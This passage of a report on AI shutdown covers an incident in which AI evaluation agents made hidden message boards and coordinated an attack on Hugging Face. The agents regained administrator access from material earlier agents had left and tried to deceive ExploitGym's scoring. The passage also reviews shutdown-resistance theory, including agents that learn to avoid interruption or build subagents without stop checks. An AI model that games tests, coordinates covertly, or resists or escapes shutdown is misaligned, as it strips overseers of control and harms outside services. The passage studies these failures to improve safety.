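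OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. METR reports that researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. Later that day they found a new way to leave each other messages in the rebuilt service. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01, less than 63 hours after the rebuild, and notes that it had trained these agents while the first board existed. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of work that agents did together on the main board set up that day.

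Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at once. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, but it doesn't know why. All eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, but the agents' messages remained on their message board. METR found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier agents had developed.

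### The stops of 19 and 20 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring alert drew OpenAI's attention to the package service again. The same day, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access, which didn't require the earlier agents to be running.

Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert, and started to disable the test. By 20 July OpenAI had blocked the test from running. In the early hours of that day, responders shut down six pods that models had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI at first blocked all outbound network access from its research workloads. It also cut them off from the package service, which it later removed from their environment.

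By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family of models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another version from the same family, which the earlier shutdown had missed and which had been carrying little traffic.

The table compares OpenAI's response in early July with its response from 19 July onwards.

| Part of the system | 5 to 7 July | From 19 July |
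|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | Some paused, then resumed | Active ExploitGym runs stopped, new ones blocked |
| ExploitGym | Kept in use | Disabled |
| Package service | Rebuilt with known weaknesses blocked | Cut off, then removed from the research environment |
| Message board | Erased by the rebuild | Storage areas disabled |
| Model | Kept in use | Shut down, weights locked |

### What the independent report could confirm

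Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts. They confirm that new message boards appeared on 8 July, though their times differ slightly from OpenAI's. METR found agents exchanging messages by 17:00 UTC. At about 23:00, an agent that didn't know of this channel posted the first message on what became the main board. The agent had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could write there, so OpenAI's time of 16:01 may refer to one of the agent's test entries.

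The researchers had much less evidence about the first board. They saw one transcript from before the rebuild, which shows an agent discovering a message board, but they relied on OpenAI's word that the rebuild had erased the board. Their work did not cover 19 and 20 July, so OpenAI is the only source for what it stopped on those days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but adds that nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

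OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that any important redactions are marked in the text. The researchers left much of the reading to AI agents and sometimes took a while to catch the agents' errors. These limits matter less for the basic sequence of rebuild, restart and new board, on which both reports agree.

### Why the message board came back

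OpenAI, not the agents from early July, launched the runs in which the second board appeared. The case is therefore evidence of what can happen when operators restart a system after removing only some of the causes of its behaviour, rather than evidence that software can restart itself after a shutdown.

The test was one of the causes that remained. According to OpenAI, ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could not solve a task in the intended way looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI describes them as seeking solutions from Hugging Face, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could deceive it. In both accounts, tasks that agents could not solve prompted much of the search. Those tasks were still in the test on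 7 July, as was a package service that many agents shared.

It is harder to say how much the model's training contributed. OpenAI thinks that the reinforced habit of using improvised channels probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. But the agent that founded the main board seems to have thought of the idea on the spot. In its transcript, it concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents used the same service, and only then thought of asking them for help. A model without the habit might have done the same under those conditions. Giving the same tasks to a version trained before May would help settle the question, but METR had no access to the model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers no longer did either.

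OpenAI also restarted the evaluations without fully understanding what had gone wrong. The responders on 27 June had known about the message board, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of the board and its significance. They dealt with a security breach in one service and fixed the flaws they had found. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it has since written new rules for handling such incidents.

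Lu calls for checking the configuration before a restart and reviewing any saved state that the system will reuse. Such a review might have caught the leftover material that agents used on 19 July. It would have found less on 7 July, when the service was new and the old messages were gone. To prevent the second board, the review would also have had to cover the tasks, how the service was shared and the model's training.

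## What damage can the shutdown itself cause?

A shutdown can do damage in four ways, even when it stops everything it was meant to stop. It can interrupt a transaction halfway, so that two sets of records disagree. It can switch off a function that was keeping something safe, such as cooling. It can leave a device carrying out its last command with nothing to send the next one. It can cut off a service that people and other systems depend on. Stopping in stages often avoids the damage, but it takes time, during which the dangerous system can keep acting.

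### A payment made twice

Suppose a subagent in the purchasing system has to pay a supplier's £8,000 invoice. It sends a payment instruction to the bank and then marks the invoice as paid in the firm's ledger. The manager kills the subagent between the two steps. The bank pays the supplier, but the ledger still lists the invoice as open. At 02:00 the nightly job starts a new agent, which finds the open invoice and pays it again. The supplier has now received £16,000, although every part of the system worked correctly.

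If the subagent instead marks the invoice as paid first and is shut down before it contacts the bank, the supplier gets nothing and nothing in the ledger shows the error. Within one database, engineers can combine both changes into a single transaction, which the database either completes or cancels after an interruption. That doesn't work here because the bank and the firm keep separate databases.

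Some protocols make separate databases change together. A coordinating program sends each database a request to prepare, then sends the order to go ahead once all have confirmed they are ready. A database that has confirmed keeps the affected records locked until the coordinator's decision arrives. An operator who kills the coordinator before then can leave records locked on machines that the shutdown was never meant to affect.

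The usual remedy for double payment is a unique request identifier. The firm creates and saves the identifier before the first attempt, and the subagent attaches it to the payment instruction. The bank stores the identifier with the result. When the new agent sends the same identifier at 02:00, the bank's system finds the earlier payment and returns its result without paying again. The agent can then correct the ledger.

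This fails if the new agent uses a different identifier, because the bank will treat its request as a separate payment. Ordinary code should therefore derive the identifier from the invoice number, since a language model might invent a new one or split the invoice into two payments that match nothing in the bank's records. The bank must also keep the identifier until the system restarts. If it deletes identifiers after 24 hours and the firm leaves its system off for two days, the firm can still pay twice.

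### What compensation can undo

An identifier prevents a second payment but doesn't correct a mistaken first one. For that, the firm needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund or a cancellation. Engineers can pair every step of a long task with a compensating action, an arrangement called a saga. If a subagent has booked a lorry, ordered steel and paid a deposit when the manager kills it, a recovery program asks for the deposit back, then cancels the steel order, then releases the lorry.

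The recovery program has to survive the shutdown, and it needs a record of the completed steps and credentials that still work. If a manager revokes all the firm's credentials, the system can no longer place orders, but the recovery program can't cancel existing ones either unless it has its own credentials.

Compensating actions often recover only part of the loss. A supplier may keep the deposit or charge for a cancellation, and Knight Capital could sell the shares it had bought by mistake only at a loss. Some effects can't be undone, such as a message that has been read, a deleted file that had no backup, or a drug that a pump has delivered. An identifier can stop a restarted agent from repeating such an action, but it can't reverse the first one.

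### Devices that hold their last command

Many industrial devices keep to a setting until a controller sends a new one. If the controller stops communicating, the device either holds its last setting or moves to a preset one, and engineers can usually choose which.

Suppose an agent is filling a 10,000-litre tank at 50 litres a minute and will close the valve when the tank is full. An operator shuts down the agent when the tank holds 6,000 litres. If the valve keeps its last setting, the tank overflows 80 minutes later, though a check right after the shutdown would have found nothing wrong. A valve that closes when the signal stops would prevent this. But the same type of valve would be dangerous on a furnace's cooling water supply, because losing the signal would cut off the water.

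A shutdown can also leave software settings in an unsafe state. An agent may silence an alarm or open a gap in a firewall during a job, planning to reverse the change afterwards. If someone stops the agent before then, the alarm stays silent or the gap stays open.

### Decay heat in nuclear reactors

Operators can stop the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep fission going. The reactor remains dangerous because the rods don't affect the radioactive fragments left by earlier fission, which continue to decay and give off heat.

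This decay heat begins at roughly 6 to 7 per cent of full power. It falls to about 1.5 per cent after an hour, 0.5 per cent after a day and 0.2 to 0.3 per cent after a week. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, the decay heat after a day is still around 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 20 tonnes of water an hour, so the cooling must keep running long after the reactor has stopped.

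When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, so cooling depended on diesel generators. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the generators and electrical equipment. Unit 1 lost its cooling almost immediately. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam kept Unit 3 cool for about a day and a half and Unit 2 for nearly three days. Fuel then melted in all three reactors. The overheated fuel rods reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded in several reactor buildings. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

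At Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, a protective feature made things worse. The reactor had an emergency cooling system that needed no pumps, and a circuit that closed the system's valves if a pipe burst. The designers had set the circuit to close the valves if it lost power too, which was the safe choice if a pipe might have burst. The flood cut the power, and investigators appointed by the Japanese government concluded that the system provided little cooling afterwards.

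An AI system can perform safety functions that its operators overlook. If one of the purchasing firm's subagents also reads safety notices and blocks recalled parts, stopping it could let those parts reach the production line. Before an emergency, the firm needs to know which functions must continue and have another way to perform them.

### Cruise, October 2023

Driverless cars show how hard it is to choose a safe way of stopping. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

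Pulling over was a safety measure, meant to get a car out of traffic after a collision. In its recall report to the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, which made the car pull over. The company recalled 950 cars to change this behaviour. California's regulators suspended its permits, and Cruise eventually ceased operations (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

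The car would have done less harm in this case if it had stayed where it was. But a rule of always staying put would leave a car blocking a motorway lane after a minor bump. A controlled stop relies on the system's model of its surroundings, which may be the part that has failed.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood at junctions and in traffic lanes.

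SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, counts over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that number probably refers to stoppages, not cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's own data, submitted to the state regulator, listed 1,593 stoppages. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, gives the company's Bay Area fleet as just over 800 cars, so some must have stalled more than once.

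The effects on emergency services are clearer. According to SFCTA, staff or first responders had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

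Nobody had ordered this first stoppage, and the shutdown that Waymo later ordered went better. The company paused its service at 6 p.m., told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces text messages between the mayor and Waymo's chief executive. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor wrote that a car was blocking a fire engine. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive replied that all cars had pulled over or were heading back to base, and that staff had cleared the reported locations before 7 p.m. She also apologised that nobody had told the mayor.

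Waymo says the power cut and the dark signals were the main cause of the gridlock. That is plausible, but the company has an interest in saying so, and it doesn't explain the wait on the hotline. Waymo has since begun giving its cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The staff who were supposed to help stalled cars also became a bottleneck when many cars needed help at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

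A car that stands still with its systems running also uses energy, and may eventually be unable to move out of the way. In July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

### Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu halted in Wuhan, the first mass stoppage of robotaxis reported in China. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were too frightened to get out. One saw an on-screen message promising staff within five minutes, but nobody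 came. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* says local media reported passengers stuck in their cars for nearly two hours.

Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure" whose cause they were still investigating. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" procedure that made them stop where they were, and several rear-end collisions followed. The column cites no official finding for this. If it is right, a safety rule that was reasonable for one car became dangerous when it stopped a whole fleet at once.

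The column also describes a draft national standard, completed in June, that would require a car to be able to control itself safely when its connection or remote help fails. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China allowed robotaxis to operate again in July after a suspension of several months.

Leases raise the same problem. If a part's lease could expire in the middle of a task, the part needs to be able to finish safely without a connection.

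### Choosing between an immediate and a controlled stop

An immediate stop limits what the system can still do, whereas a controlled stop limits the damage from the interruption. If *h* is the expected harm per minute while the system keeps acting, *T* the minutes that a controlled stop takes and *A* the extra damage from stopping abruptly, the immediate stop is better when

*h* × *T* > *A*.

Suppose that each excess order in the purchasing system costs £50 to cancel. At two orders a minute, *h* is £100 a minute. A controlled stop takes half a minute, so the delay costs £50. An immediate stop would leave one order in doubt, and tracing it would take £80 of staff time, so the controlled stop is £30 cheaper.

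This assumes that the controlled stop works. If it fails with probability *q*, the operator waits for *T* minutes and then has to stop the system abruptly anyway. The immediate stop is then better when

*h* × *T* > (1 − *q*) × *A*.

With the same figures, stopping immediately becomes the better choice once *q* exceeds 37.5 per cent. A manager who has just seen the orchestrator ignore its instructions might reasonably put the risk higher than that. The harm per minute can also be far greater. The £80 hardly matters if the subagents might be signing a £20,000 contract every minute, because half a minute's delay could then cost £10,000.

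These figures are usually guesses, but comparing them can still help in choosing how to stop a system. An immediate stop suits a system that does little harm when it halts and a lot of harm while it runs. If interrupting the system is risky and it is still reliable enough to finish in an orderly way, a controlled stop is better. Many systems contain components of both kinds. Reactor operators, for example, stop fission at once but keep the cooling on. The purchasing firm could similarly cut off its agents' ability to buy at once and leave the check for recalled parts running, if it has reason to trust the component that does the checking.

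### Services that depend on a widely used model

Shutting down a model that many organisations use could cause the most damage. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji et al., November 2026), an overview of shutdown options from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that a stop can be narrow or broad at every level. An operator can block one network address or many, and disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader stops may cause more collateral damage, so the paper recommends looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident.

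The Indian Express argues that an abrupt shutdown could disrupt daily life because power grids and financial systems are closely connected. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that workflows built on a model could fail overnight, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model. These are predictions, and Barlet and Guccione both work for companies that sell security products. How much a shutdown would disrupt a particular hospital or bank depends on what it uses the model for and whether it has a fallback.

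The closest real case is the US government's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users. Users in the UK lost access without warning, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. DevX's *AI Safety Shouldn’t Mean Hitting the Kill Switch* reports that people who defend computer systems objected because they had been using such models to find and fix security flaws, while attackers could carry on with other tools. If they are right, the order took away a security tool as well as a commercial service.

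Because comparable models stayed online, customers who could switch to one of them lost less, but so did anyone who wanted to misuse the withdrawn models. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that a harness can move to another company's model when its connection to the first one fails. Shutting down one model could therefore fail to stop an agent that has a fallback, yet still disrupt a small firm that has none.

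Narrower measures reduce this risk. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, recommends that firms be able to isolate a high-risk system without disabling unrelated services, for example by freezing its queues or blocking its tools. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, lists measures that range from slowing a model down to shutting it off, including moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The bill also lists disruption to critical infrastructure as a risk to consider.

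### When continued operation is worse

Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a broader, more disruptive shutdown may still be justified, depending on the extent of the incident. If an agent has escaped its test environment without the operator's knowledge, the operator may need to take several broad measures at once, because nobody knows exactly where the agent is running.

Waiting for a more precise measure can also cause damage. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, bases its case for a shutdown power partly on the OpenAI agents that were active on the internet for four days before the attack on Hugging Face ended. The damage from waiting was better measured at Knight Capital, where leaving the router connected cost the firm about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting it would have interrupted service for customers,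 but they could have sent their orders to other brokers.

The most extreme version of this argument concerns an AI system that threatens whole societies. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, has examined measures with worldwide reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. One is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a wide area. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a press report on his paper, describes the intended scenario as grave enough to justify "significant collateral damage", but Vermeer finds that every option has significant limitations and risks. A measure that destroys hospitals' computers and still leaves the AI system running would be worse than doing nothing, so even a severe threat can't justify a shutdown attempt that is unlikely to work.

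### What an operator has to compare

The operator has to compare the harm from leaving the system on with the harm from turning it off, over the same period. Turning it off has a one-off cost, *A*, and a continuing cost for each hour without the service, *d*. If the system would otherwise do harm at a rate of *h* per hour for *D* hours, and the stop works, shutting it down is better when

(*h* − *d*) × *D* > *A*.

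Suppose the purchasing system's overbuying costs the firm £6,000 an hour, and the firm has two days of stock. During those two days, *d* is close to zero, so an £80 problem with one order is no reason to keep the system running. Unless staff have started ordering by hand, the production line stops when the stock runs out, and the firm then loses £10,000 an hour, more than the overbuying cost.

Whether a shutdown does more harm than letting the system run depends on the system's worst plausible behaviour as well as its average behaviour. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of causing a £10 million loss in the next hour has an expected loss of £100,000 for that hour, even though it will probably cause no loss. Operators rarely know such probabilities, but they can more easily find out whether the harm would be reversible. A firm can catch up after a few hours without its purchasing system, but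 it cannot undo the leak of a customer database. If the system controls a ventilator, shutting it down may itself cause irreversible harm.

The harm from a shutdown tends to be easier to see than the harm from letting a misbehaving system run. Customers complain within minutes when a service disappears, but the damage from the system may be uncertain or still building up. To keep this from delaying a shutdown, a firm can decide in advance which signs justify an immediate stop and who can order one without first finding the cause.

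## If an agent accepts shutdown, will the agents it creates or works with accept it too?

If an agent accepts shutdown, the agents it creates or works with won't necessarily accept it too. Theorists have found conditions under which they do, for example when every agent can see what the others did, or when the value of one agent's action doesn't depend on another's. Many real systems don't meet these conditions. A queue keeps running after a shutdown because it receives no signal to stop, but an agent may also keep running because it has learned, or calculates, that it does better when nobody stops it. When theorists write that such agents "want" or "prefer" things, they mean only that the agents act as if they did, as Thornley notes in *The shutdown problem* (2024).

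### One agent that learns from interruptions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Interruptions can reduce that reward, so the agent may learn to avoid them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. On half of its trips outside, it rains and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

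Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. An agent's policy, *π*, gives the probability of each action in a given situation. During an interruption the agent follows another policy, *ρ*, such as standing still. An interruptible agent then takes action *a* with probability

*P*(*a*) = *θI* × *ρ*(*a*) + (1 − *θI*) × *π*(*a*).

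In the simplest case, *I* is 1 if someone has pressed the stop button and 0 if not, and *θ* is the probability that the agent responds to the button. If *θ* is 0.9, pressing the button makes the agent stand still nine times out of ten.

An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not change what it eventually learns. More exactly, for any interruption rule and any behaviour during interruptions, there must be a way to raise *θ* towards 1 that still lets the agent's own policy become as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The agent then acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it learns neither to avoid the button nor to seek it.

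Whether an agent meets this condition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that store an estimate, *Q*, of the future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the latest action towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × (the highest *Q* among the possible next actions)
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × (the *Q* of the next action the agent actually takes)

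Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When a person stops the robot outdoors, the action it takes next is standing still. Sarsa uses the value of that action, so it lowers its estimate for going outside. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best action available outdoors, which is carrying a box, even if the person prevented it.

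Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to prove that Sarsa can learn to avoid interruption. An agent can earn 1 per step on a route where people may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step by staying where they can't. With *γ* at 0.5, the first route is worth 2 without interruptions and the second is worth 1.8. If the agent responds to interruptions at least half the time, the first route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay where people can't interrupt it. A modified version, Safe-Sarsa, updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action that the interruption imposed, so it learns the same values however often people interrupt it.

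The proofs for these two methods assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in all of them. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers chose the right reward.

The method is unsuitable for an emergency stop during training because the agent has to keep exploring. An agent that always stopped at the same point would never learn what happens after it, so *θ* has to start below 1. Under one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the agent can ignore up to 10 per cent of stop orders in a situation it has visited 100 times, and up to 1 per cent after 10,000 visits.

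An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare for a stop. For example, a purchasing agent trained this way wouldn't hurry to record a payment before a planned shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, as an open problem that may need a completely different solution.

### Several agents that learn together

Giving every agent a safely interruptible method does not make the group safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for getting too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake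 when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to tailgate because it loses less reward that way than by being slowed down. When snow falls and Adam needs to brake, he can't do so safely.

Although nobody ever interrupted Bob's car, it learned from the interruptions of another agent. Adam's stop control still works, but what Bob's car learned prevents him from using it.

The original definition compares an agent with the best possible policy, but in a group, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose dynamic safe interruptibility, which sets a condition on each step of learning. Given the agents' current estimates, the situation and the action taken, the probability of any particular update must not depend on *θ*. Dynamic safe interruptibility also requires the agents to keep exploring despite the interruptions.

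Agents that can see one another's actions can meet this condition with an ordinary method such as Q-learning. Each agent keeps a separate estimate for every combination of actions, so an interruption changes how often a combination occurs but not what the agents learn from it. The drawback is that the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of agents. If each agent has ten actions, four agents have 10,000 combinations in every situation, and ten agents have 10 billion.

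Independent learners avoid this cost by keeping estimates only for their own actions, but they can't tell whether a poor result came from their own choice or from an interruption of somebody else. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. Suppose the second agent currently favours 1 and picks at random with probability *ε*. When the first agent chooses 0, the probability of a match is

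(*ε*/2) × (1 − *θ*).

With *ε* at 0.2, that is 10 per cent without interruptions and 1 per cent when *θ* is 0.9. The first agent learns to rate 0 lower than it would without interruptions, although the rules of the game have not changed.

The remedy is to signal all the agents whenever anyone interrupts one of them, and have them all discard what happened in that step. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners then meet the condition. A large group can lose most of its experience this way. If people interrupt each agent independently in 5 per cent of steps, four agents can use 81 per cent of their experience, but 50 can use only about 8 per cent.

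Discarding experience can also mislead the agents. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the decision to interrupt a step depends on the situation before it, not on its outcome. For example, if a manager stops a purchasing agent because it has just placed a ruinous order, engineers can safely discard the interrupted step that follows. But if they also discard the order, the agents never learn that such orders are ruinous.

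These proofs apply to agents that store their estimates in a table and do not communicate. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a neural network might learn too much from the situations that interruptions push the agents into, and they leave that case to later work.

### Agents that create other agents

Safe interruptibility concerns a fixed group of learners, whereas an orchestrator can add new agents to a system at any time. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, require a corrigible agent to create only corrigible agents. They study a simplified case in which programmers can press a shutdown button, and look for a goal that meets five conditions. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue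 its normal goal.

One proposal starts by combining two utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every outcome. The agent maximises its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a shutdown utility if someone does. The difficulty is choosing how much utility to assign to a shutdown.

Suppose the purchasing orchestrator's best plan is worth 100 if it keeps running, and the manager has a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. The orchestrator can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90, but either change reduces the plan's value by 5. The table shows the expected utility of each choice.

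| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

The orchestrator acts to prevent shutdown if it values shutting down too little, and acts to bring it about if it values it too much, and might even misbehave so that the manager presses the button. Soares and colleagues therefore set the value of shutting down equal to the most the agent could achieve by continuing, which here is 100. The orchestrator then gains nothing by influencing the button, a property called utility indifference.

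An indifferent orchestrator has no reason to build subagents that obey the shutdown button. Suppose a stop check in a new subagent lowers the value of the plan from 100 to 98, perhaps because the check takes time. In the simple model, the value of shutting down depends only on whether the orchestrator itself shuts down, so it is 100 with or without the check. The check therefore lowers the orchestrator's value when nobody presses the button and never raises it, so the orchestrator leaves it out. Even if the check didn't lower the plan's value, the orchestrator would have no reason to prefer an obedient subagent.

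An obvious correction is to count a shutdown as successful only if the subagents stop too. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the hoped-for result, in which an agent that values being suspended after a press would write the necessary code itself and preserve the behaviour in any subagents it builds. If a shutdown that leaves a subagent running is worth 0, omitting the check lowers the orchestrator's average from 100 to 50, so it includes the check. But this correction brings back the incentive to interfere with the button. An orchestrator with a disobedient subagent gets 100 if nobody presses the button and 0 if someone does, so if it could rule out a press with little effort, it would do better than with the check.

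A more general form of utility indifference, due to Armstrong, removes that incentive by compensating the agent for whatever a press costs it. After the agent's first action *a*, a press is worth the shutdown utility plus

*f*(*a*) = (expected normal utility without a press) − (expected shutdown utility after a press).

The compensation also cancels the loss from a disobedient subagent. Without the check, the shutdown is worth 0 to the orchestrator and the compensation is 100, so it gets 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. With the check, the shutdown is worth 100 and the compensation is −2, so it gets 98 either way. Because 100 is more than 98, the orchestrator again leaves the check out.

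Soares and colleagues know of no goal that meets all five conditions. They reject penalizing an agent for building others without shutdown buttons, because the agent would still gain from finding another way to get the same benefit without the penalty. They also concede that their model unrealistically assumes programmers can already define a safe shutdown.

### Later proposals and subagents

Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents than Soares and colleagues considered. Roughly, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have some preference about the button, and the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. Thornley suggests looking for a useful agent that violates one of the theorems' conditions. His term "shutdownable" covers only the agent's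 own shutdown, and he notes that corrigibility also requires the agent to stay correctable as it creates subagents.

Thornley and others later proposed building agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer a profitable week to an unprofitable one, but would have no preference between running for a week and running for a day. This weakens its reason to resist its own shutdown, but if it expects to stop on Friday in any case, it can still prefer that a subagent keep buying afterwards. Designers would need a further condition to rule that out.

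Shutdown instructability requires an agent to obey a request to shut down, and also to leave the person in charge informed and free enough to make that request when necessary. An agent could meet both requirements while its subagents keep running, unless shutting down is defined to include stopping them. Another approach ranks obedience to shutdown strictly above the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. That would remove the orchestrator's reason to omit a stop check to save 2, provided the higher-ranked goal also covers subagents.

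### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach, in which the agent has a positive reason to accept shutdown. It describes a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

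Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, and *p*(*U*) the probability that the person allows it. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[*p*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

For example, a purchasing agent estimates that an order has a 60 per cent chance of gaining £100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing £80. Placing the order at once is worth £28 on average. If the agent waits for a manager who is never wrong, the manager blocks the order whenever it would lose money, so waiting is worth £60. If the manager is wrong 20 per cent of the time, waiting is still worth £41.60. The agent stops deferring only when the manager's error rate exceeds about 35 per cent.

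An agent that is certain the order will gain £100 gains nothing from the manager's judgement. Even a 1 per cent chance that the manager wrongly blocks the order is enough to make it act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But acting alone is dangerous when the agent is certain and mistaken. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off between a robot's certainty and a person's irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when the person is not fully rational, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

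The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to serve the person's interests. A robot that doesn't care about those interests gains nothing from asking, even if it is uncertain what they are.

### Two agents that defer alone but not together

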